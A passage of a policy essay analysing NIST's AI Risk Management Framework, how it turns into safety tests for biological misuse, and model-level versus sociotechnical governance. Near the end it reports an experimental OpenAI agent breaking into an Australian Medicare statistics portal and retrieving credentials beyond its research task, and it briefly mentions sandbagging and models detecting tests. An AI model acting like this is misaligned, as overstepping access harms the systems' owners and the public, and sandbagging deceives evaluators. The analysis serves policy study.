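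Travers, a computer scientist, called managing bias essential in *Comments on the 2nd draft of the NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, but thought it took up too much of the draft compared with security. He also wanted NIST to recognise that the trustworthiness characteristics have a clear order of priority in some uses. Security engineers already set such priorities. They try to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data, but put availability before confidentiality where a service must never go down.

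The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2022) wanted to move power from developers to the people their systems affect. NIST's draft gave those people a "consultative" role, and the ACLU asked NIST to treat them as key decision-makers. It also wanted people to be able to opt out of an algorithmic evaluation without penalty, correct wrong information and contest decisions. It argued that explanations weren't enough, partly because the organisation that writes an explanation may also have made the decision. The ACLU also asked for more guidance on whether to build a system at all.

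The software industry's requests are the least predictable. BSA, a trade association of software companies, compared NIST's first draft with its own framework, marking what was comparable, incomplete or missing. As a critic of industry might expect, BSA wanted one part of the Map function to cover "impacts" instead of "risk and harms", so that companies would count benefits too. But BSA also complained repeatedly that the draft had no specific recommended practices for reducing risks. It wanted executives to decide explicitly whether high-risk systems should go ahead, independent review throughout development, and a written explanation whenever a company accepts a risk.

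The final text partly reflects these requests, although that doesn't prove that any one comment caused a change. NIST wrote in the second draft that trade-offs are "always" involved. It changed this to "usually" in the final version and added that some characteristics will matter more than others in any given situation. The addition is close to Travers's point, though it doesn't set an order of priority. NIST also moved security from fourth to third in its list of characteristics and fairness from third to last, but didn't say that the order has any meaning.

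Map 5.1 now concerns impacts, as BSA wanted. The ACLU had less success with its main request. NIST writes that a broad set of interested parties should inform the decision to deploy a system, but this still leaves the decision to the deploying organisation.

### Consensus, capture and legitimacy

NIST may have left the framework's wording open because it wanted consensus. Civil-rights lawyers, security engineers and software companies disagree about trade-offs, so a sentence they can all accept probably won't resolve any. NIST's advice to settle trade-offs in an "appropriately justifiable" way fits this explanation well, because it is hard to object to and a bank could use it to defend any of the options for its loan model.

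But NIST had decided to write a voluntary, non-prescriptive framework before it received any comments on the drafts, so it might have left the trade-offs open even if every commenter had agreed. The comments also don't suggest that vagueness was a compromise everyone could accept, since Travers and BSA both wanted more specific text.

A more worrying explanation is capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it. Companies can pay staff to read every draft, unlike most people who apply for loans. BSA's request for more detail may still be consistent with capture, because specific rules can serve an industry as well as vague ones if the industry writes them. BSA had already written a detailed framework of its own, and a NIST text that matched it would have suited BSA's members.

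Companies had little need to capture the AI RMF, because each can set its own thresholds and trade-offs without persuading NIST. Industry influence on these value judgments is therefore more likely to show in how companies use the framework than in how NIST drafted it.

The argument for wide participation also starts from the value judgments involved in governing AI. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) write that many of the choices, such as how much risk to people's health to accept in return for efficiency and innovation, are "deeply value-laden". Democratic societies normally make such choices through laws and politics that are accountable to citizens. Hadfield and Clark say there is a democratic deficit when industry sets the standards instead. Legislators have a technical deficit, because they struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones quickly enough.

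They propose splitting the work between government and private regulators. A government would set the required outcome, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions or a reasonably low rate of accidents for driverless cars. It would license private regulators that could show they achieve that outcome, and companies would have to buy the services of one. The regulators would compete to develop better methods, while the government would still make the value judgment.

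This division is neat but has two weaknesses. First, companies might prefer the most lenient regulator, so the government would need enough expertise to audit them all, which brings back part of the technical deficit. Second, a government can count frauds and accidents, but it can't wait for catastrophes to happen before judging a regulator. For the rarest risks it would have to judge the regulator's methods, which it finds hard to assess. Clark also works for Anthropic, a leading AI developer that such a system could cover. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to look closely at who would do the licensing.

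Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows certain official technical standards is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Ho-Dac (2023), in *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence*, reports that some academics and civil society groups distrust these standards because private bodies write them without democratic debate. Ho-Dac disagrees with those who conclude that standards should stay technical and leave fundamental rights to the legislature. Many of the dangers of high-risk systems are infringements of rights, so a standard for reducing those dangers has to deal with rights somehow. EU legislators did at least name the interests to protect, which are health, safety and fundamental rights. A company using the AI RMF has no such instruction from a legislature unless another law applies to it.

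NIST's open process gave the public some influence over the list of things to consider, but nobody outside the bank had a say in whether 75 fair decisions are worth 300 bad loans. The argument from legitimacy therefore supports going further than NIST did, along the lines the ACLU proposed. Travers said extra stakeholders are often a net benefit, but warned that a larger group can dilute each opinion and spends more time on communication, and that experts who lack the time or the relevant knowledge may only tick boxes.

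Much of this conflict goes away if different people answer different questions. Loan applicants know what a wrong refusal does to a family, so their views should count when the bank decides which mistake is worse. They have less to contribute to designing an attack on an AI agent. Catastrophic risks are harder to handle this way, because a company can't consult everyone who might die in an epidemic, and testers may have good reasons to keep some results secret. The most plausible substitute for consulting the people at risk is a public body that acts for them, which is an argument for involving a government agency like NIST.

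### Political edits and new names

A government agency answers to elected officials, who can change what it writes and what it is called. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become CAISI, removing "safety" from its name. A month later, the AI Action Plan included an instruction to cut misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the AI RMF. In May 2026, according to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026), NIST renamed the institute's consortium of outside organisations the NIST AI Consortium, which also omits "safety".

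The White House then issued an order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), on 29 September 2026. CAISI has since changed its name again, and its NIST page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

Critics of broad frameworks might conclude that breadth invites this sort of interference. If NIST had written only about dangerous capabilities, the White House would have found nothing about diversity or climate change to delete. The July 2025 instruction fits this explanation, since all three of its subjects are politically divisive and none is central to research on dangerous capabilities. Govern 3, a category in the AI RMF, was an obvious target because it gives priority to diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce.

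The institute tested for dangerous capabilities and was much the kind of body that critics of breadth want more of, yet it lost the word "safety" from its name a month before the instruction about the AI RMF. Its own breadth therefore doesn't explain the change. Officials may have come to associate "safety" with the wider agenda they disliked, in which case breadth elsewhere did the institute some harm. Government ownership is the simpler explanation for both cases, because whoever runs the Commerce Department can rename a narrow institute as easily as a president can order changes to a broad framework.

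The "super intelligence" order has even less to do with breadth. *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) traces it to the president's dislike of the word "artificial", which he voiced at the launch of the AI Action Plan. The president later held an online poll on alternatives and announced his choice at the United Nations a week before signing the order. The order applies across the executive branch, to documents on any subject.

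The institute's new name in 2025 doesn't necessarily mean its work changed. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* presented the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission. In its slides, NIST (2025) described CAISI as industry's main contact in the government for testing and research on "commercial AI systems". The centre's current page has nearly the same sentence, with "SI" in place of "AI".

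The consortium changed more. ANSI reports that the consortium will now concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, and that its work includes promoting American AI technology. The government agency that runs this technical body therefore gave it a broader and more commercial purpose.

The AI Action Plan wasn't entirely hostile to safety work either, since it prompted a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin announcing the report on the event, lists attacks on AI systems and harms from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions among its subjects. It also mentions future work, including collecting evidence and sharing information about incidents. Most researchers would call this safety work, even if the agency uses another name for it.

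The order on terminology could still cause confusion. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities, but the order defines "Super Intelligence" using the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. That definition, which Giella quotes, covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, so a loan-scoring model now counts as super intelligence in federal documents. California's governor has told state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", so a company that works with both governments may need two terms for the same system.

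The deletions ordered in July 2025 matter more, because they affect what counts as harm. If NIST removes misinformation from its guidance, a company can still measure how often its chatbot gives false answers, but it has one less reason to do so. The effect on fairness is harder to predict. NIST could delete every reference to equity and still ask organisations to compare error rates between groups, or it could cut the fairness guidance much further than the instruction requires.

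Publishing test methods separately from the framework partly protects them, because officials can then change the list of harms without changing the methods. NIST already does this with its draft on measuring uplift. But the people who apply and update the methods still work for the same government as those officials.

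## How a general requirement becomes a technical test

An instruction to evaluate a model for safety becomes a technical test once someone has decided four things:

- the target: what the testers measure;
- the method: how they measure it;
- the limit: what result counts as failure;
- the consequence: what happens after a failure.

A bank could measure the difference between two groups' false positive rates (the target) on last year's loan applications (the method). It could count a gap of more than two percentage points as a failure (the limit) and refuse to use a model that fails (the consequence). Without a limit, the bank's engineers could measure the gap every month and never learn whether it was too large, and even with one, they could go on using a failing model if failure had no consequence.

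Different people can make these four decisions. Following one risk through several documents, starting with the most general, helps show who makes them in practice. Suppose a company is about to release a general-purpose model and worries that it might help someone make a biological weapon.

### An inequality with two blanks

Three outcomes in the AI RMF's core matter most here. Under Map 1.5, the company determines and documents its risk tolerances. Under Measure 2.6, it regularly evaluates the system for the safety risks it has identified and demonstrates that the system is safe, that it can fail safely and that the remaining risk is within those tolerances. Under Manage 1.1, it decides whether development or deployment should proceed.

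Together these outcomes have the form of a test. Part of Measure 2.6 is an inequality:

remaining risk ≤ risk tolerance

The company has to estimate the remaining risk itself, because NIST gives no method for doing so, and it also chooses its own risk tolerance. It compares the two to decide under Manage 1.1 whether to release the model, but either decision satisfies Manage 1.1.

NIST is more specific about the target, though this doesn't help much with biological weapons. The safety metrics in Measure 2.6 cover reliability, robustness, real-time monitoring and how fast people respond when the system fails. These suit a system that causes harm by failing. A model that helps an attacker may be working perfectly, and greater reliability would make it more helpful to them. The company could do very well on all of these metrics and know nothing about biological misuse, unless it had already listed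 misuse as a risk.

### About thirty actions and no limit

NIST's Generative AI Profile, formally *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), includes misuse among the risks for companies to address. Its first area of risk is information or capabilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Biosecurity specialists could comment on this category in the draft, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security did so in its *Response to NIST AI 6001 RFC* (2024).

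NIST suggests seven actions for Measure 2.6 and links three of them to CBRN risks. The company should look for dangerous information in its training data, verify that the system properly handles requests for help creating weapons, and regularly evaluate whether people can get around its safety measures. Under Govern 1.3, NIST also suggests that the company write a test plan before it develops highly capable models, set minimum thresholds for approving a release, and plan how to halt a system that poses an unacceptable risk.

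This gives testers a usable target. It also calls for a method, a limit and a consequence, but the company has to work out most of the details. NIST doesn't define "properly" or suggest where to set the minimum thresholds.

The advice is also scattered. NIST links about thirty actions to CBRN risks across seventeen subcategories, and a testing team would have to collect them. It suggests no actions for Map 1.5 or Manage 1.1, which cover risk tolerance and whether to proceed. The working group behind the profile covered only four themes: governance, testing before deployment, incident disclosure and content provenance (where a piece of text or an image came from). NIST left some subcategories for later.

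As a result, provenance appears in unexpected places. Four of the nine actions for Measure 2.7, the outcome on security and resilience, mention it. One of them is to survey users about their satisfaction with AI-generated content and whether it seems authentic to them. This survey is listed before the action on simulated attacks. NIST doesn't present the list as an order of priority, but this is still some of the best evidence in its text that breadth dilutes technical advice.

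The lack of a limit is easier to defend, because it would have been hard to justify a precise pass mark for a test that nobody had yet validated. NIST concedes that current tests may be inadequate, unsystematic or poorly matched to real use. The studies it had in 2024 suggested that language models were little more help than a search engine in planning a biological attack. NIST noted that the effect of better models would depend on whether access to information was a main barrier for attackers.

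### Guidance written to fit the framework

In *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022), Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues at UC Berkeley assumed that NIST might lack the resources to cover catastrophic risks in depth. They therefore drafted short pieces of guidance themselves, which NIST could insert into version 1.0 of the AI RMF or companies could use alongside it.

The researchers set demanding criteria for these pieces. Each had to be clear enough to act on, compatible with other standards and with the way companies already manage risk, and likely to stay usable for about ten years. Users had to be able to measure the results or at least document them. Each piece also had to stand alone, so that NIST could reject one without losing the rest. If the researchers couldn't yet meet all the criteria on a subject, they recommended covering it in later versions.

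The pieces that met the criteria covered how to identify possible misuses, include catastrophic risks in assessments, protect human rights and report risks. One piece, a scale for rating the size of an impact, closely follows the scale in NIST's SP 800-30 and adds factors that could lead to severe or catastrophic consequences for society.

Barrett and colleagues left more technical ideas for later, including measures of how well a system's behaviour matches its designers' goals, measures of its potential to improve itself, and tools for specialists who test safety and robustness. The AI RMF could therefore take in focused guidance on catastrophe, but at first this guidance was mostly about process. A framework devoted entirely to catastrophe would also have lacked good ways to measure these things in 2022, so breadth probably wasn't the main obstacle.

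The researchers also asked for a separate profile for the most advanced general-purpose models, and then wrote one themselves. The current version is *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025). It keeps the AI RMF's functions and numbering but names nine steps as the minimum for its users. These steps draw on 11 of the framework's 72 outcomes, which gives developers the short list that NIST didn't provide.

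For the biological risk, this minimum is a clear improvement on the core. The company has to consider biological weapons among the foreseeable misuses of its model and judge whether the impact could be catastrophic. It uses red teams, people who play the part of attackers, to look for dangerous capabilities. It checks all nine steps at every major decision about whether to go ahead, including decisions during development, when stopping may be easier than just before release.

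The profile also addresses two problems that a company could easily miss. One is sandbagging, in which a model does worse than it could on a test of dangerous capabilities, so that a low score is falsely reassuring. The other is deciding which organisation should do each task. Barrett and colleagues assign a task to an organisation that has substantially more information or ability than others in the supply chain, so a company that builds a customer-service app on someone else's model would not have to run its own biology experiments.

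The Berkeley profile still doesn't set a limit on how much risk is acceptable. It requires its users to set risk-tolerance thresholds, but its example for this step is NIST's sentence about ceasing development when catastrophic risks are present, and NIST hasn't defined "catastrophic."

### Designing the experiment

The most detailed guidance on method is the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also known as NIST AI 800-1. It is voluntary and covers only deliberate misuse, not accidents. As far as public records show, it is still a draft. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* invited comments on the second version until 15 March 2025. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* ends on that date, and a March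 2026 update to Werner's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024) still calls the guide a draft. The draft took its definition of the models it covers from an executive order that the president has since rescinded.

In the draft, the developer starts before training by describing who might misuse the model, what chain of tasks they would have to complete, which of those tasks the model could help with, and what harm would follow. It then estimates the marginal risk, which is the risk the model adds beyond that from tools people already have. Testers begin with cheap tests and move on to more expensive and precise ones if the results suggest danger or are inconclusive.

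An appendix on chemical and biological risks describes four types of evaluation:

- automated benchmarks, with hundreds or thousands of questions;
- assistant tasks, in which the model gives guidance on a task and graders score it against set criteria;
- expert assessment, in which specialists explore what the model can do;
- uplift studies, which compare how well people perform with and without the model.

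The institute considers uplift studies generally more reliable than expert assessment, because they measure what people actually achieve. Testers can replace dangerous tasks with harmless ones that need similar skills.

The advice on running an uplift study is much more concrete than anything in the AI RMF. Participants should have about the same expertise as the supposed attacker, and testers should measure their skills on the first day rather than rely on self-reports. The groups must not share information. Analysts should look closely at the best performers, because a few very successful people could pose a serious risk even if the average participant gained little.

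The institute also wants studies large enough to rule out a "concerning" effect. This is where a missing limit causes practical trouble. Suppose 10% of participants complete a harmless practice task without the model, and the testers want an 80% chance of detecting a concerning rise, with the usual 5% significance threshold. A standard approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

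n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the success rate without the model and p₂ is the lowest success rate with the model that would count as concerning. If p₂ is 30%, each group needs about 60 people. It needs about 200 if p₂ is 20%, and about 680 if p₂ is 15%. A company that hasn't decided how much help is too much can't know how many people to recruit.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute left that decision to the developer, who records why the risks of a deployment are "within the organization's risk tolerances". It suggested leaving a margin of safety, with a larger margin for more severe or less certain risks. If the developer can't manage the risk adequately, it should consider changing or delaying the deployment. If no practical safeguard is sufficient, delaying development may also be appropriate.

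One of the institute's own examples shows how easily testers can go wrong without a limit. In it, laboratory studies have found that model A gives people substantial help with a dangerous task, and model B scores significantly lower on related questions. B's developer might conclude that its risk is manageable, but B could score well below A and still be dangerous. The comparison would be more convincing if studies had found A harmless and B scored no higher.

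Even a company with a clear limit would have trouble estimating the remaining risk alone. It knows what its model can do, but government agencies know more about who might attempt an attack and how likely they are to succeed. The institute therefore recommends that companies and agencies work together on these assessments.

The table shows who makes each decision about the biological test.

| Document | Target | Method | Limit | Consequence |
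|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI RMF core | Company | Company | Company | Company decides whether to proceed |
| Generative AI Profile (NIST) | NIST | Mostly company | Company | NIST suggests a plan to halt; company writes it |
| Berkeley profile (Barrett and colleagues) | Researchers | Researchers, in outline | Company | Researchers say when to decide; company decides |
| AI 800-1 draft (U.S. AI Safety Institute) | Institute, with details from company | Institute, in detail | Company | Institute suggests changes or delay; company decides |

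### Methods from cybersecurity

In cybersecurity, NIST's SP 800-53 fills part of this gap by listing about 1,000 detailed security controls in 20 families. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) found no equivalent for AI and recommended that NIST or an industry body write one.

Ee and colleagues describe the AI RMF's approach as functional, because it sorts work by type of activity. An advantage of this approach is that good governance and protection against insiders help with many threats, including unknown ones. But it can be difficult to tell from a list of functions which activities matter most, or whether they cover a particular threat. They therefore propose adding two methods from cybersecurity.

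A life-cycle method assigns safety work to each stage of a model's development and use. For the biological risk, a developer might filter the training data, test the model during training, limit who gets access at release and watch for misuse afterwards. Ee and colleagues want more of this work to happen early, as it now does in software security.

In a threat-based method, researchers compile the techniques that attackers use, or could plausibly use, and match them with defences. The MITRE ATLAS database already covers attacks on AI systems, such as getting around a model's safeguards. Ee and colleagues would add attacks that people carry out with AI systems, the kind that matters for biological weapons. They warn that access to such a database might have to be restricted because it could help attackers.

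They justify combining methods by defence in depth, the principle of never relying on a single layer of protection. They cite a 1961 accident in which a B-52 broke up over North Carolina and released two nuclear bombs. One bomb began its detonation process. The fall disengaged one of its four safety mechanisms and the aircraft's break-up made two others useless, leaving a single switch to prevent an explosion. The four layers gave much less protection than they seemed to, because one accident could defeat several of them at once. Similarly, a company that relies on refusals, filters and monitoring should test whether one trick gets past all three.

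The 2025 draft on misuse has much of what Ee and colleagues wanted, since its practices cover the whole life cycle and begin with descriptions of attackers. But NIST published it separately, so a company that reads only the AI RMF won't find these methods. Ee and colleagues still recommend starting from the AI RMF, which they considered the most developed of the available options.

### Proving that the risk is low enough

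Better methods would still leave each company to choose its own limit. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that regulators choose it instead. Before going ahead, a developer of a high-risk system would have to show that its activities keep each kind of risk below a set level. A developer that couldn't show this couldn't proceed, even if nobody had shown that its model was dangerous. The paper's illustrative limit for biological weapons is 1 in 100,000.

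This approach is closer to the AI RMF than it may seem, because Measure 2.6, read literally, also calls for the company to demonstrate that its system is safe and that the remaining risk is tolerable. But under Measure 1.1 a company can document a risk that it can't measure, and nothing in the framework's core requires it to stop. Wasil and colleagues would treat being unable to measure a risk as a reason to stop. They also want a regulator to review the evidence, whereas a company using the AI RMF reviews its own.

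Their limit for biological weapons needs more work before anyone could enforce it. They cite a rule that requires nuclear reactor designers to show that core damage is expected less than once in 10,000 years, but their own limit does not specify a period. If it applies to each developer each year, ten developers over ten years could create about a 0.1% chance of disaster. If it applies to each model and each developer releases ten models a year, the chance rises to about 1%.

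It is also hard to see how a developer could prove such a low figure. To show with 95% confidence, by trials alone, that an event has a probability below 1 in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 independent trials without the event. A developer cannot release a model 300,000 times, so it would have to build the figure from parts, such as a 1 in 10 chance that someone makes a serious attempt, a 1 in 100 chance that they get past the safeguards and a 1 in 100 chance that the model's help then makes the difference. Multiplying these gives 1 in 100,000. If any one of them is really ten times higher, so is the total risk.

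Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that new research is needed. They want evidence about a model's outputs, internal workings and training, and about its developer's security, safety culture and readiness for emergencies. But they report that research on models' internal workings had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument, and that models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. In 2024 their proposal would therefore have been mainly a barrier to releasing high-risk models. That could be acceptable to someone who thinks catastrophe is likely, but probably not to someone who expects large benefits from those models.

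*Affirmative safety* also lists example limits for discrimination, misinformation and economic shocks. The list is broad but specific, with a number for every risk, although critics of the AI RMF often treat breadth and vagueness as one fault. Evan Murphy helped write both *Affirmative safety* and the Berkeley profile, so the people involved don't form two opposing camps.

Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, argues more bluntly that an organisation can comply fully with the AI RMF and still not know whether a system is safe enough for a hospital or a power grid. This is a little unfair, because Manage 1.1 calls for that decision, and a company that had really achieved Measure 2.6 would have compared the remaining risk with its tolerance. But Saparning is right that the company wouldn't know whether its tolerance was reasonable. A hospital that tolerated too many deaths could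 find the remaining risk within its tolerance and wrongly decide to use the system.

Saparning proposes a licence for each use of an AI system. Assessors would score the system from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment, effects on third parties, human control and how easily others can audit it. In high-risk uses, the system would have to reach a threshold on every score. Like the AI RMF, Saparning leaves the thresholds blank, so it is less precise than it looks. Each jurisdiction would set its own. The rule also makes sense only if a high risk score means low risk, but Saparning defines that score as the expected probability and severity of harm. The main advantage is that the company seeking the licence wouldn't choose its own pass mark.

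### Whether profiles can fill the gap

Defenders of the AI RMF can reply that these critics are judging it as if it were meant to be complete. NIST wrote a general core so that people could fill in the details for particular technologies, as the Berkeley researchers did. A bank would have no use for the design of a biological uplift study, and a core that included one would have to change whenever testers found a better method.

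This is a good answer for the target and the method, but a weak one for the limit. NIST defines a profile as an implementation of the framework based on the "risk tolerance, and resources of the Framework user", among other things. More profiles of this kind could produce better tests while each company still decided what counted as failing them.

The AI RMF contributed little technical content to the biological test. The methods in the 2025 draft came from research on dangerous capabilities, and the institute wrote the draft under an executive order and a national security memorandum that called for guidance on testing. The institute would probably have written something similar without the AI RMF, although it borrowed the framework's definition of risk and referred readers to it. The Berkeley profile draws more on the AI RMF because it uses the framework's structure, but it adds most of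 the material on catastrophe itself.

The framework mostly organized technical work that other people had done, which has some value. The Berkeley researchers could add actions from the Generative AI Profile to their own because both documents use the same numbering, and a risk manager who has never read a paper on biosecurity can find the relevant advice next to familiar headings. The AI RMF also requires the company to compare the remaining risk with a tolerance and decide whether to proceed, which would be useful if the company had a defensible tolerance.

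NIST could help with that without becoming a regulator. It could publish default limits for a few severe risks. For example, it could specify how much a model can raise novices' success on a harmless practice task before its release should be delayed. Companies could choose a different limit and explain why. The defaults would be value judgments and might be badly wrong, but testers could at least use them to calculate how many participants to recruit.

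## General-purpose models, changing uses and the pace of revision

A limit on how much a model may help novices would apply wherever the model runs. In most of the AI RMF, however, NIST wants organisations to assess a system in its context of use, meaning its purpose, its setting and the people it affects. A hospital can do this for a diagnostic model, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't, because thousands of customers may build the model into products the developer never hears about.

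NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the AI RMF, warns that developers often lack information about how people may use their systems. A company that adopts someone else's model may overlook risks that the developer never considered. The developer and the company may also measure risk differently, and the developer may not disclose its methods.

Suppose a film-recommendation app and a service that advises nurses on drug doses use the same model, and each puts 10,000 questions to it a day. If 1% of the answers are wrong, each service gets 100 wrong answers a day, but the consequences are very different:

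expected harm = error rate × number of questions × average harm per error

The developer can estimate the error rate from its tests, but only the customers know the other two figures, so neither side can calculate the risk alone. The developer's estimate may also be wrong, because nurses ask different questions from its testers.

NIST's answer is that everyone involved shares responsibility, which gives little guidance to a developer who doesn't know who its customers will be. In their 2021 comments, Barrett and colleagues had warned that assessments of intended uses would miss other foreseeable uses and misuses, and that this would matter more as systems became more general. They gave the example of GPT-3, a language model that sometimes outperformed systems built for a single task. They proposed a more definite approach that began with an "assessment of generality", ideally a quick and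 inexpensive check of how many different jobs a system could do. Most systems would need nothing further, but a very general one would get a deeper assessment that looked beyond its intended uses and further into the future.

NIST did not make generality one of its seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The proposal to include it looks good in retrospect, because a developer can assess a model's generality without knowing who its customers will be.

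### Fixing the model or its surroundings

A developer that can't foresee how its model will be used can still train it to refuse dangerous requests, and the refusals carry over to every product built on the model. Customers mostly lack the access and expertise to do this training themselves. This is the main argument for model-level governance, in which rules and safeguards apply to the model before anyone builds on it.

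Deirdre Mulligan, Nik Marda and Victor Zhenyi Wang, who write on technology policy, argued against this approach in March 2026. They want policymakers to begin with a harm, trace everything that contributes to it, and only then decide where to intervene. In their view, harm arises in a sociotechnical system, meaning the technology together with the people, organisations and rules around it. Each company can reduce the hazards in its own component, meaning the conditions that could lead to harm, while people suffer as much harm as before, because much of the harm comes from how components interact. For example, long conversations can weaken a chatbot's safety training in ways its developer didn't anticipate.

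Mulligan, Marda and Wang compare the model to a levee. New Orleans got a $14.5 billion flood-control system after Hurricane Katrina, but they attribute the storm's nearly 1,400 deaths to weakened public services and crumbling infrastructure as well as to the broken levee. This is a fair point about what else needed fixing but would be a poor argument against levees, and they don't use it as one. They call work on models necessary but insufficient, so their dispute with the other side is mostly about how much of the effort should go to models.

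Mulligan, Marda and Wang approve of the sociotechnical approach in NIST's AI RMF, but think that the agency's later work, like that of the UK's AI Security Institute, has concentrated too much on testing models with methods borrowed from industry. This is almost the reverse of the usual complaint, that the framework covers too much to be technically useful. If they are right, writing a broad framework did not stop NIST from running a narrow technical programme. However, their evidence is mostly what official guidance covers, which can't show whether a wider programme would have prevented more harm.

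Under this proposal, a company that deploys AI would assess only the harms from its own use, rather than every risk, and would work backwards from each harm. It would also bring in outsiders with relevant knowledge, because it may lack the expertise and independence to judge the risks alone.

Which side is right depends partly on how many models there are. Suppose five models could each cause some harm at any of 10,000 sites. Changing a model protects every site against it, so five changes would remove the danger completely. Strengthening the sites instead would take 10,000 changes, though each would protect a site against all five models. With 5,000 models, many of them modified copies of ones that anyone can download, changing models loses most of its advantage. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue similarly that strategies to control which AI systems people develop and how those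 systems spread become less feasible as developers multiply, and that they also obstruct beneficial uses. The paper recommends adding societal adaptation, which means reducing the harm expected from a capability that has already spread.

If four of the five models become safe and people use all five equally, accidents fall by 80%. But someone who wants to do harm can switch to the fifth model, so deliberate misuse may hardly fall at all.

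In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) advise policymakers to identify, as precisely as they can, the harm and the actor best placed to prevent it. This makes it hard to choose between models and their surroundings as a general rule. One case of deliberate abuse and one accident show how much the right choice can vary.

### Image-based sexual abuse

Mulligan, Marda and Wang apply their approach to image-based sexual abuse, which is making or sharing intimate images of someone without their consent, including realistic fakes made with AI. They look at three places where someone could intervene.

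Real images of this kind can end up in training data. Model developers could search for them, but dataset compilers are probably better placed to, because they control what goes in and one clean dataset serves every model trained on it. The compilers could use databases from StopNCII and Take It Down, which work with victims to identify reported images.

Mulligan, Marda and Wang agree that a model's developer is well placed to act against fake images of real people, since the image itself is the harm. In September 2024 several developers promised the White House that they would stress-test their models for such images, and some promised to remove nude images from the training data of certain models. Developers still need help from victims' groups to decide what counts as abuse.

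Once a nonconsensual intimate image exists, other companies have to act. Payment firms promised to help limit the services that businesses selling these images can use, and Microsoft promised to pilot the removal of reported images from Bing's search results. The Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove an image when a victim notifies them.

Model-level governance does fairly well in this case. A model's refusal prevents the image from being made, whereas a takedown begins only after someone has posted it and the victim has found out. But people make these images deliberately, so they can look for a model that doesn't refuse. Changing a model also can't remove a real photograph from a website, while takedown rules cover both real and fake images.

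The argument that one fix should reach every product also supports fixing the dataset here, not only the model. But removing every reported image would not stop a model from making fakes, because it can combine ordinary photographs of a woman with what it has learned from other people's nude images. Mulligan, Marda and Wang give no figures on whether abuse fell after the promises of 2024. Their case is good evidence that several kinds of company can help, but it doesn't show how much any of them did.

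### An agent in a Medicare portal

In June 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls it the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The model was for internal use and had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products.

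Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, reports that the model's task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. OpenAI sets such questions in training so that its models learn to find and analyse public information, and nobody had told this model to attack anything. When it had trouble finding the figure, it discovered a way into the non-public part of the portal and read technical files and source code, still looking for the answer. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records.

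Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from documents tabled in parliament:

| Date | Event | Days since breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has documented the breach by this date, after reviewing billions of runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
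| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |

The news reached the prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator nine days after the email. The email also said OpenAI had found no evidence of access to credentials, but the company's later statement, which Gibson reproduces, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved.

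Mulligan, Marda and Wang's proposal to make deployers responsible for the harms of each use does not fit this case well, because nobody had deployed the model. Only OpenAI could have watched the agent or cut off its access. Its review found activity affecting three other Australian bodies, including one case in which agents used an exposed access key. A restriction at OpenAI could therefore have protected several sites at once. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its handling of it.

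But much of what OpenAI changed lies outside the model. According to Gibson, it expanded its monitoring and added network restrictions and controls to block live internet access. Services Australia could also have protected the portal against every attacker, human or AI, by fixing the flaw earlier. And no test of the model would have revealed that an urgent warning could go unread in a public inbox for almost 36 hours. So although the breach supports putting responsibility on the developer, most of the remedies are sociotechnical.

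The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* is similarly broad, covering safe AI development, reporting duties and how agencies share information. The government accepted all 18 recommendations in November. However, officials will only consider time limits for reporting such incidents, so companies don't have a new duty yet (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026).

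The AI RMF advises considering a lower initial priority for systems that interact only with other computers and were trained on non-sensitive data. This advice might seem badly wrong for the OpenAI agent, which had no human user during the run and spent its time on websites. A hurried risk manager might have put an internal experiment like that near the bottom of the list.

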